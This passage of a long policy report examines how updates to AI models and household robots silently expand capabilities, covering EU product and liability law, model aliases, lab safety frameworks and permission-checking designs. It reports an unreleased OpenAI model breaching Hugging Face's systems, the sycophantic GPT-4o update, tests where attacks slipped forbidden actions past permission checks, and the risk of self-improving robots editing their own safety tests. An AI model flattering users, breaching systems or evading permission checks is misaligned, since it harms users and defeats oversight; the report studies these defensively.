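| Cyber Resilience Act | Almost certainly | Whether an attacker could misuse the new function |
| Machinery Regulation | Probably not, if the robot is a household appliance | Nothing, unless the robot is in scope |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Nothing, but the maker answers for the result |

The answer is clearest under the Cyber Resilience Act. An update that lets a cleaning robot cook changes the robot's purpose and means that somebody who hijacks it could start a fire, so the robot would need a new assessment. That assessment would cover cybersecurity, such as whether a stranger could turn on a burner from the street, but not whether the robot reliably turns the burner off when the soup is hot.

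The Machinery Regulation may not cover that second problem, because household appliances intended for domestic use are generally outside its scope, according to CE Check's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, and fall under the rules for electrical equipment instead. A vacuuming robot is presumably an appliance. A humanoid that does housework is harder to classify, and its maker has an incentive to call it an appliance. If the regulation did apply, whether the updated robot counted as a new product would depend on the safeguards the update required. A robot that might tip over when it holds a full pan at arm's length would need measures to keep it stable, which meets the third condition. If it needed only a few lines of code to keep it away from the stove when a child is in the kitchen, the maker could argue that the condition was not met.

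The AI Act helps even less. The 2026 amendment leaves AI in machinery mostly to the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. For other products, an AI component is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessor. Under the amendment's introductory text, AI that merely assists users or adds convenience has no safety function, and a maker would be sure to cite this. But the amended definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a stove function seems a good example. Even so, the robot's AI is probably not high-risk, because household appliances rarely need an outside assessor.

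The General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products in the European Union since December 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act refers to it as the fallback for safety risks that no more specific law covers. The regulation requires products to be safe, and makers and authorities must consider a product's evolving and learning functions when they judge this. Its test for substantial modification closely resembles the one in the Product Liability Directive, although it mainly serves to make someone other than the original maker responsible for a change.

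The maker would break the law if it sent out an unsafe stove function. But in most of these cases it would judge the function's safety itself, and no outsider might check until after a fire. The FDA's method would stop the same update much earlier. If the robot were a medical device with a plan for better vacuuming, cooking would be a new intended use, and the maker would have to apply again.

### A promise of "future skills"

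Now suppose the original paperwork did contain one sentence saying that the robot would gain "future skills" by update. The company could argue that it had foreseen the stove function and that the update was therefore not a substantial modification.

The laws differ on where a manufacturer must have foreseen a change. The AI Act refers to the initial conformity assessment, and the Product Liability Directive to the initial risk assessment. The Machinery Regulation refers only to what the manufacturer foresaw or planned. On a literal reading, an internal schedule that lists a cooking feature for 2030 might be enough to count as planning it, even if nobody had considered the risk of burns.

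The argument should fail under the other two laws, because a manufacturer whose risk assessment never mentions heat has not foreseen the risk of a fire in any useful sense. CERRE notes that even under the AI Act's exception for systems that keep learning, changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The Commission reads the Cyber Resilience Act similarly. But no EU law defines how specific the description must be, and CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment.

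A broad first assessment can be legitimate. If the company had worked out in 2029 how the robot could use a stove safely, tested it and described the safeguards, that would be better than a hasty assessment a year later. A broad description is a problem when the assessment behind it is thin. An authority could address this by asking the maker to show the hazard, the safeguard and the test for each new skill it says it foresaw, which is roughly what the FDA asks for.

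Makers won't know in 2029 what a robot will be able to learn by 2032, so they should assess any skill they didn't foresee when it is ready. For a product that the maker assesses itself, this takes some weeks of its own engineers' time, which is modest for an update that teaches thousands of robots to handle fire.

### Who pays when an update causes harm

If a robot burns down a kitchen, anyone harmed would sue the manufacturer first. Under the Product Liability Directive, they have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale.

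A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. If another company wrote the robot's stove function and the manufacturer authorised it, the update still counts as being under the manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies robots without the manufacturer's permission and sells them on is itself liable as a manufacturer.

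A family could struggle to prove the defect if their only record of the software burned with the robot. Once the claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

An owner who declined an update may share the blame, depending on what the update was for. Someone who declined the stove function has done nothing to cause an accident, because a robot that only vacuums is as safe as before. Someone who ignored a security fix has a weaker claim, because the directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Its introductory text gives negligently failing to install an update as an example. Under the same text, a manufacturer should not be liable for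 a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. The manufacturer could still be liable for a flaw that was in the product when it was sold.

The hardest case is an owner who refused a security fix because it was bundled with the stove function. The directive has no rule on whether that is negligent. A court would presumably consider whether the owner knew about the security problem and whether refusing was reasonable for, say, a parent of small children. The Cyber Resilience Act should help the owner from December 2027, because a manufacturer that could have supplied the fix separately, but didn't, will have weak grounds for blaming the owner for refusing both.

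An injured guest has usually made none of these choices, so the guest has no fault that would reduce the claim. If a defect and the owner's carelessness both contributed to the injury, the guest can still recover the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the owner under national law. If the only problem was a fix that the owner never installed, the guest may have to sue the owner instead.

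## What do AI labs do when they change a model that agents already run on?

The European Union's product laws mostly don't cover general-purpose assistants, so the company that trains a model largely decides how to handle changes to it. A user might install a coding agent in March, give it access to a code repository and an email account, and never open the settings again. By September, the agent could be running on a far more capable model.

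### How a new model reaches an old agent

An agent of this kind consists of a model, which decides what to do, and a program that carries out the decisions. The program runs on the owner's computer, while the model usually runs in a data centre. At each step, the program sends the lab's servers the work so far, a list of available tools and the name of the model to use. The servers look up the name, run the matching model and return its answer, such as an instruction to run a command. The program then runs the command if the owner's settings allow it.

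The model name an agent uses can be a snapshot, which means one fixed version, or an alias, which the lab can point at another version at any time. When the lab moves an alias, the agent's next request goes to the new model, which gets the same tools and passwords. The agent's permissions don't change, but a better model can do longer and harder tasks with them. An owner who let an agent run any command, knowing that it could barely run the tests, might not give the same freedom to a model that can find security holes.

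DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Other companies also change which model a name refers to. Google's cloud documentation describes an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes aliases that "update over time". Groq, which runs other companies' models, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

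A developer who wants to avoid surprises can use a snapshot, but labs eventually retire those. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed the same model until 10 September. Retirement at least forces someone, usually the developer who built the agent, to choose a successor. The agent's users may never learn which model name it requests.

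Even with a snapshot, the lab can still change the filters and servers around the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 worse even though customers were still requesting the same model. Routing errors alone affected up to 16% of requests.

Small changes can also break an agent. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks the later version put around its code. A person would delete the marks, but a program that runs the code automatically would fail.

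### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard to measure how much AI companies tell the public about changes to their models. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run models made by others. The 29 core questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety tests. Four other questions apply only to the hosts.

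The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20, and Meta came last with 8. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two of the questions don't apply to Cohere, which has no chatbot.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
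| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| States which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Changelogs record new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Only three or four of the nine companies document these behavior changes (the paper gives both numbers). Agent owners need this information because a change to the model they already use matters more to them than the launch of a new one.

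The companies test their models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 with a forty-page report of safety results. The report calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but OpenAI sells developers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking its test results to the model it sells. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust that Anthropic's servers are running that snapshot.

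Labs could provide better evidence of whether a model has changed. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so any change produces a different code. An evaluator can record the hash and check months later that it is the same, though they still have to trust Replicate to run the version it identifies. Labs may have good reasons not to reveal everything about their servers, but publishing a table showing which snapshot each alias points to would take them very little work.

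Outsiders could also test the models, but six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit or might prohibit this. Cohere, which did well on disclosure, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. The other five bar customers from using their services to develop competing products, which a company could interpret as covering a comparison it dislikes.

One person did all the scoring for the scorecard, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently. They used only public documents and ordinary access to the models, so a zero means they found no public evidence of a practice, and the company may still follow it. A company that changed its models every week and wrote everything down would also outscore one that never changed them and published nothing. The total is therefore a poor guide to how stable an agent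 will be, and the individual answers about pinning and changelogs are more useful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when their plans were plainly bad for them. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of its own testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the other results and released the update. None of its release tests measured flattery. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

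A larger trial would not have revealed the model's flattery, because staged rollouts catch only the faults that someone is measuring. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them more.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases for bad behaviour even when the measurements look good, to add an opt-in test phase, and to announce even subtle updates. These were sensible changes, and with the last one OpenAI came close to admitting that it should have told users. But in September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was switching some sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the model if asked, which helps only people who already suspect a switch. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026. ChatGPT still does not show which snapshot is answering.

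Users had no say in the April update and could not go back to the previous version until OpenAI restored it for everyone. Because the model runs on a server, OpenAI could replace the bad version for hundreds of millions of people within days, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their computers by hand.

An overly agreeable agent could do more damage than a chatbot with the same fault, because an agent with access to the user's accounts might carry out a bad plan rather than just praise it.

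### When does a lab test a model again?

The largest labs publish safety frameworks that describe when they will test models for dangerous capabilities. These frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as models helping people make biological weapons. They differ on whether a change to an agent's tools or permissions can trigger a new assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering such changes. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Besides new frontier models, its examples include:

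- an agent that substantially advances what AI systems can do
- a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability
- a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as major new features, if it makes the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable.

New tools and wider permissions could both fall under the last example. The framework lists restricted permissions as a possible safeguard in case a model acts against its users' intentions. If OpenAI relied on that safeguard for a release and then loosened the permissions, its original safety argument would no longer hold.

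However, OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people would die or be badly injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An update that let an assistant spend its owner's money without asking would fall far below that threshold.

OpenAI also has a reasonable argument for not repeating its tests whenever somebody connects a new tool. It tests a model at its highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in a version that almost never refuses, so the result should already allow for many of the tools that customers add later. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a single test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A test of whether a model could help someone attack a power station is also a poor guide to how often it would delete the wrong folder.

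OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI (2026)). It uses a lower threshold that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reason to believe its earlier case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. That could happen if further training changes the model's capabilities, if the way OpenAI builds the model into its own products increases the risk, or if there is a serious incident. Changed tools could count as part of how a model is built into a product, but the framework does not mention system prompts.

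OpenAI also considers every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) focuses more on the model itself. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not list new tools, prompts or permissions as reasons for such an analysis.

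Elsewhere, Anthropic's policy does consider access. One risk category covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", because such a system could do lasting damage through sabotage. If millions of installed agents gained access to company servers, this risk might grow without any new model. Anthropic would presumably discuss this in its next regular report, up to six months later. Anthropic also commits to reporting noteworthy changes to its safeguards and to trying hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

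Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model before its first public release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A new tool might give a model a meaningful new capability, but the wording leaves Google to decide whether it does.

None of these frameworks would clearly have required a new assessment of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The update was small and didn't greatly increase the model's capabilities, and the problem it caused was flattery, which isn't a weapons risk. OpenAI's newer framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its work on that risk as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

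The labs can also change these commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stopped alone might only give the lead to careless ones. This is a serious argument, but customers should still treat a safety framework as a statement of current plans, not as a guarantee.

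### What the law requires for modified models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

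The law leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to the companies. A large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a report. Outsiders can then compare the explanation with what the company does, but a company that sets a high threshold will have few modifications to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting is useful after a changed model has caused serious harm, but it doesn't help owners find out about the change beforehand.

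The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It goes further than the state laws in covering changes to a model's tools. Companies that sign its safety chapter must update their safety report when something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks. The code's examples include giving the model more tools and training it further. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. As with the labs' own frameworks, the duty applies only to very large risks. Companies send the report to the EU's AI Office, not to the people whose agents have changed.

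A separate EU guideline suggests that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this measure suits further training but misses many other changes. A new system prompt or a wider set of permissions takes no training, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed what the agent did. They propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with defined triggers for disclosure and new tests.

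### Who gets a new model first

Labs have become more careful about releasing new models, and events in 2026 gave them good reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that another unreleased model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. It had rated all earlier models "high" or lower.

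OpenAI paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. On 1 September, the company confirmed Astra's cyber capability rating in *Path to Astra*. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards for release.

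Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Both decisions protected people who already had agents installed, because an alias cannot point to an unreleased model.

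Labs also give some customers more access than others. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, but exempts certain trusted users. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a model only to people who are unlikely to misuse it.

Choosing trusted customers makes sense if the main worry is a malicious user, but it is less obviously right if the worry is an agent's mistakes, because an honest company can still give an agent far too much access.

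### What an installed agent may do with it

These examples suggest that labs control who receives a new model but seldom limit what an already installed agent may do with it, though there are several exceptions.

The clearest exception is inside OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. Work with Astra now requires the strictest isolation. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be critically capable, it also began monitoring all use of the model with tools, including use outside training and tests. Staff are expected to stop the work if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes.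 OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI thus treated a more capable model as a reason to reconsider which tools the model could use, even though the tools had not changed. An owner whose coding agent moves to a much better model has the same reason to review the agent's permissions, but usually has no security team and may not know that the model has changed.

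Filters are another exception, because when a lab releases a stronger model with stricter filters, every agent that uses the model gets the filters too. An installed agent might therefore gain general ability while losing the ability to help with certain kinds of hacking. The filters limit what the agent may do only in the few areas where the lab fears a catastrophe, such as biological weapons, and they don't prevent everyday errors like emailing the wrong client.

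Coding agents are the best counterexamples, because their makers gave them permission settings early on. By default, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs most commands, and the owner can approve a command once or permanently. OpenAI's Codex can run in a sandbox that confines its changes to one folder and cuts off the network. These limits stay in place when the model changes, so they protect the owner against new kinds of action. For example, a new model running in that sandbox still can't use the network.

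The protection is weaker when the owner has already approved the action. Permission to run a script is harmless if the model can only run the tests that came with the project, but a more capable model might write its own script to reorganise a database. The owner's saved approval specifies the command but not the model, so it carries over to a model the owner has never tried. Turning off the program's automatic updates wouldn't prevent this, because the model changes on the lab's servers.

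It is unclear how often this causes trouble. Abraham and Bucknall list tool access among the things companies change after release, but none of their 29 questions covers what happens to an agent's permissions. A better model may also make fewer mistakes with the access it has, so an owner who kept an old model for safety might well end up with more files deleted by mistake.

Labs also cannot always set the limits. When a lab makes both the model and the agent, as with Claude Code and Codex, it could ask owners to confirm the agent's permissions after a major model change. If another company builds the agent, however, the lab may see a list of its tools but not what they can do to that company's business. For example, a tool named "update record" could correct a spelling mistake or approve a loan.

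Companies that use agents can do some of this checking themselves. Chishti and colleagues propose that a company write down what its agent must always do, group its tests by type of risk, and adopt a new model only if it passes in every group, because an average score might hide a serious failure in one area. The researchers tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins held up well from one model to the next, but tasks that required strictly formatted data often went wrong, and one model wrote its answer in the wrong programming language.

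In the same trial, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a hint that Anthropic silently changed something. The evidence is weak, because models often give different answers to the same prompt, as the team's repeated runs showed. This makes it hard for any customer to distinguish an update from random variation.

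*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter system for banks. Each bank would keep a live register of its agents' model versions, tools and system prompts, and an agent without a valid entry could not run. If the provider changed the model, the register would update the agent's status automatically. Agents often depend on each other's work, so a failed check would also block every agent that relied on the failed one, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running.

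The bank's register would detect a new model by regularly checking which version the provider's servers report they are running. If a provider changed the model but kept the same name, the register would show no change and the agent would keep running.

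## How can an update be delivered without switching on new powers unasked?

A maker can install new software without activating all of it, which leaves time to ask the owner before switching on the rest. Several designs use this delay, and they work best together because each misses some changes that another can catch.

### Separate channels for fixes and features

The simplest design delivers security fixes separately from new functions. The fixes install automatically overnight, while new functions install only if the owner approves them. For example, the owner of a home robot running version 4.0 can stay on version 4 and still get 4.1 and 4.2, which only close security holes, or move to 5.0 if they want the robot to cook.

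Long-term support versions of Linux and some web browsers have for years delivered security fixes largely without new features, mostly for organisations that want to avoid unexpected changes. Starting in December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible.

This makes more work for the maker, whose engineers have to adapt and test each fix for every version still in use. The maker will eventually stop supporting version 4, so the owner can keep getting fixes without upgrading for a long time, but not forever.

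Security fixes are harder to separate from new abilities in AI models than in ordinary software, where an engineer can usually point to the lines that close a security hole. Training can change a model's weights all at once, so a new model may be better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page and also better at breaking into accounts. The maker can't ship the first improvement without the second, so an owner who needs the safer model has to accept its new abilities too. Something outside the model therefore has to limit what it may do.

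### Installed but switched off

A new ability can arrive in an update and stay off until the owner enables it, as the agent setting in Windows does. This protects owners only if the setting stays as they left it, unlike Apple's setting for its AI features. The maker also shouldn't be able to change the setting from its own servers. A device could prevent this by accepting the change only with a signature from the owner's phone.

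With an AI model, it matters where the switch acts. A maker could build it into the training, teaching the model to leave medicines alone until the owner agrees. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn an operator's rule well enough to be trusted with it. Three small models became more cautious in general, but they did little or no better than models taught a scrambled rule with no usable content. Two leading commercial models made reasonable choices whether or not they had learned the rule. Those choices came from their general training, which the operator had not written and could not inspect.

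The test used only 14 scenarios, and the researchers built the alternative they recommend. Still, the result supports putting the switch in a separate program that intercepts each action before the robot carries it out. That program can stop the robot from picking up medicines even if its model has detailed information about them.

New functions that are switched off by default may stay off, since many people never change default settings. A single clear request to the user when the function arrives would help. Code that is switched off can also contain security holes, so the maker has to keep patching functions that hardly anyone uses.

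### Comparing permissions before and after

Each version of the software can come with a machine-readable list of what it is allowed to do. Before a new version starts, the device compares the new list with the old one. If the new list allows anything the old one did not, the device asks the owner and keeps to the old list in the meantime.

Chrome applies this idea to extensions, the small programs that people add to the browser. If an update needs a permission that calls for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. The rule is strong because ignoring the request doesn't count as agreement. It discourages developers from asking for more access than they need, since they lose users who don't respond to a new warning. But it also gives them a reason to ask for broad access at the start, because an extension that can already read and change every web page can gain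 many new functions without triggering another warning.

Android has been more lenient with related permissions. From 2014, Google's app store let an automatic update add a permission if the user had already accepted another from the same group. An app that could read text messages could therefore gain the ability to send them, which can cost money. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have had to request sensitive permissions while running. But an app that already holds one permission in a group may receive another without a new dialogue box. Google has made exceptions. Since Android 10, for example, an app has needed a separate permission to track the phone's location in the background.

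The groups reduced the number of questions, but they sorted permissions by subject when the difference that matters to the owner is often between reading and acting. A list for an AI agent should also record limits and supervision, as in this invented example of a home assistant:

| Permission | Before the update | After the update | Ask the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send messages | After confirmation | Without confirmation | Yes, because supervision falls |
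| Spend money | Up to €20 per order | Up to €20 per order | No |
| Unlock the front door | Never | When a visitor gives a code | Yes, because the action is new |
| Read the calendar | At any time | Only on request | No, because access shrinks |

A comparison of names alone would find the door but miss the messages, because "send messages" is on both lists.

Relying on an action's name also causes problems during use. In a software test, Qin and colleagues ran 32 attacks designed to get forbidden actions past a permission check, for example by reaching a protected file through an alias. A check based on the action's name let through 75% of them, one that looked for forbidden text let through 50%, and one that inspected file paths let through 25%. A program that traced what each action touched stopped all 32.

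That program worked because the test allowed only a limited set of structured actions. Computer scientists have shown that no program can work out in advance what every possible piece of code will do. Following the effects of a robot's arm in a kitchen is also harder than following changes to files. Makers can get closer to the test's conditions by giving the agent a short list of well-defined actions, but this makes the agent less flexible.

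### Three triggers for changes that a permission list misses

A permission list doesn't change when a better model takes over the same tools. The three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose would also catch changes of this kind:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores shift beyond a set threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Repeat the full safety evaluation, and possibly reconsider who is legally the model's provider |
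| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes the system prompt, filters, tools, computing budget or another part around the model | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the most useful of the three for people who run agents. It needs no threshold, so a company can't avoid it by calling a change small. It would have covered both the outdated instructions that xAI sent to Grok and the 25-word limit in Claude Code. But it also produces a long log, and an owner could easily overlook the one entry that matters.

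Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative thresholds for the capability and drift triggers, so somebody still has to decide which behaviours to measure and how much change is too much. They also warn that companies may tune their models to the tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

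Several companies' terms restrict benchmarking, so the proposal would also legally protect good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

All three duties inform the public or regulators, and none requires the owner's agreement. A maker could easily add that requirement by asking the owner for new consent whenever the component trigger involves a new tool or the capability trigger involves a new kind of action. Companies will probably resist even the duties to inform, which add compliance costs and make quiet fixes harder.

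### Counting changed decisions

A simple way to measure drift is to give the old and new versions the same requests and count how often they choose different outcomes:

drift = requests with different outcomes ÷ all requests

Suppose a maker replays 1,000 saved requests to a home assistant. For each one, the assistant can act, ask first or refuse.

| Old version | New version | Requests |
|---|---|---|
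| Any outcome | The same outcome | 960 |
| Asked first | Acted | 25 |
| Acted | Asked first | 10 |
| Refused | Acted | 5 |

Forty outcomes changed, so drift is 4%. A maker that compared only the totals would see just 20 more actions, because the 10 new questions partly offset the 30 new actions.

The 4% figure doesn't measure how much each change matters. The ten requests where the assistant now asks first are a small nuisance, but the five it used to refuse could include unlocking the door for a stranger. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging whole AI systems instead of single models, includes update drift among the things operators should report and sets a separate upper limit on the probability of each kind of severe failure. If a maker applied such limits to updates, 50 improvements to message wording could not make up for one unauthorised payment.

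Drift also doesn't measure how the device carries out its decision. A robot that hands over a cup both before and after the update counts as unchanged, even if it now moves twice as fast.

Zero measured drift does not prove that nothing changed, either. Qin and colleagues gave 24 questions about permissions and oversight to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, and both scored 24 out of 24. A maker could have swapped one for the other without the test detecting it. More questions help, but by the rule of three, even 1,000 requests without a single change are consistent with a drift of up to 0.3%. If 10,000 homes each make 50 requests a day, that allows up to 1,500 changed decisions daily.

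Because an AI model's answers vary from run to run, the maker should also compare two runs of the old version first. If 3% of the outcomes differ between those runs, a 4% difference between the old and new versions is much weaker evidence that the update changed the model's behavior than it seems.

The same measure can test whether a switched-off ability is really off. With the switch off, the new version should refuse everything the old version refused. If it does anything the old version refused to do, that is a reason to stop the release.

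### Upgrades in simulated robots

Very few experiments have examined what a robot does when its permissions change while it is working. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, a set of tests, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated household robots and changed their software mid-task. Some updates only raised a version number, while others altered a permission or withdrew an ability. The robot was supposed to notice the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and then continue or stop.

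The tests recorded how often the robot detected the upgrade, how often it broke the new permissions, and how well it adapted its plan. Four planning programs each went through 25 upgrades:

| Planner | Upgrades detected | Rate of permission violations | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action it rates most feasible | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
| Aims only to finish the task | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
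| Writes its own control code | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| Aims to finish the task, with permission and version checks | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

The three planners without checks finished every task, but often by doing things the update had just prohibited. An owner who judged them by results would not have noticed these violations.

As expected, a planner with a version checker detected every new version. Its adaptation score was only 0.32, which suggests that blocking a forbidden step is much easier than finding a permitted way to do the job. The checks also had a drawback, as the planner left five of the 25 tasks unfinished. The researchers had built about a fifth of the scenarios so that no action could satisfy every rule, which may explain some or all of those five.

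Qin and colleagues wrote the rules that defined a correct response, and two of the rival planners were simplified imitations of published systems. They acknowledge that nobody has shown a high score predicts fewer incidents in real homes. The results support the claim that task success is a poor test of an upgrade more strongly than the claim that these checks would work in a kitchen.

### Robots that go on learning after sale

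The designs so far assume that the maker releases a new version that somebody can examine. A robot that learns in its owner's home may change every day without any release. There is good reason to allow this, because robots can improve by teaching themselves. *Governable Individuals* describes an Nvidia system, ASPIRE, that writes its own robot skills and keeps those that pass tests. Its success rate on long tasks it had not seen before rose from 4% to 31% without human help.

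Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, treat each change that the robot wants to keep as an update that needs approval. They propose four checks:

1. The change must be small enough to detect and reverse if it goes wrong.
2. It must work in a simulation before the physical robot uses it.
3. It must not weaken a protected set of safety skills.
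4. It must fit what the operator and users want.

People must be able to pause the learning, restore an earlier state and lock critical parts throughout the process. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces the third check. The second check is less reliable than it seems, because a simulation describes the robot's body as it was when last measured. If the gripper has worn since then and now slips, the simulated robot may pass a test that the real one would fail.

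A robot should not approve its own changes. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that a system may propose a new skill but should not be able to edit the safety tests or widen its own permissions. They give the example of a robot that learns a fast reaching movement in an empty room and later uses it near people. Skills that pass their own tests can also be dangerous when combined.

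*Governable Individuals* proposes a fixed contract for each robot that lists its purpose, its permissions, its prohibitions and who may update it. The robot can learn anything that stays within the contract, and it logs what it learned. To go beyond the contract, it needs the operator's cryptographic signature. For example, a robot that notices a glass shelf bending is allowed to learn to grip lower, but not to make a rule from that experience that lets it override its grip limits whenever it is unsure.

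This would stop a vacuuming robot from teaching itself to cook, but it would not stop the fast reach if the contract already allowed the robot to pick things up. Eide and Holt address that risk by limiting a learning robot's autonomy. In their draft scheme, a robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through tested releases, can reach the second-highest of six autonomy levels. A robot that learns on site is capped one level lower. One that learns from a whole fleet is limited to supervised work unless each site approves its changes.

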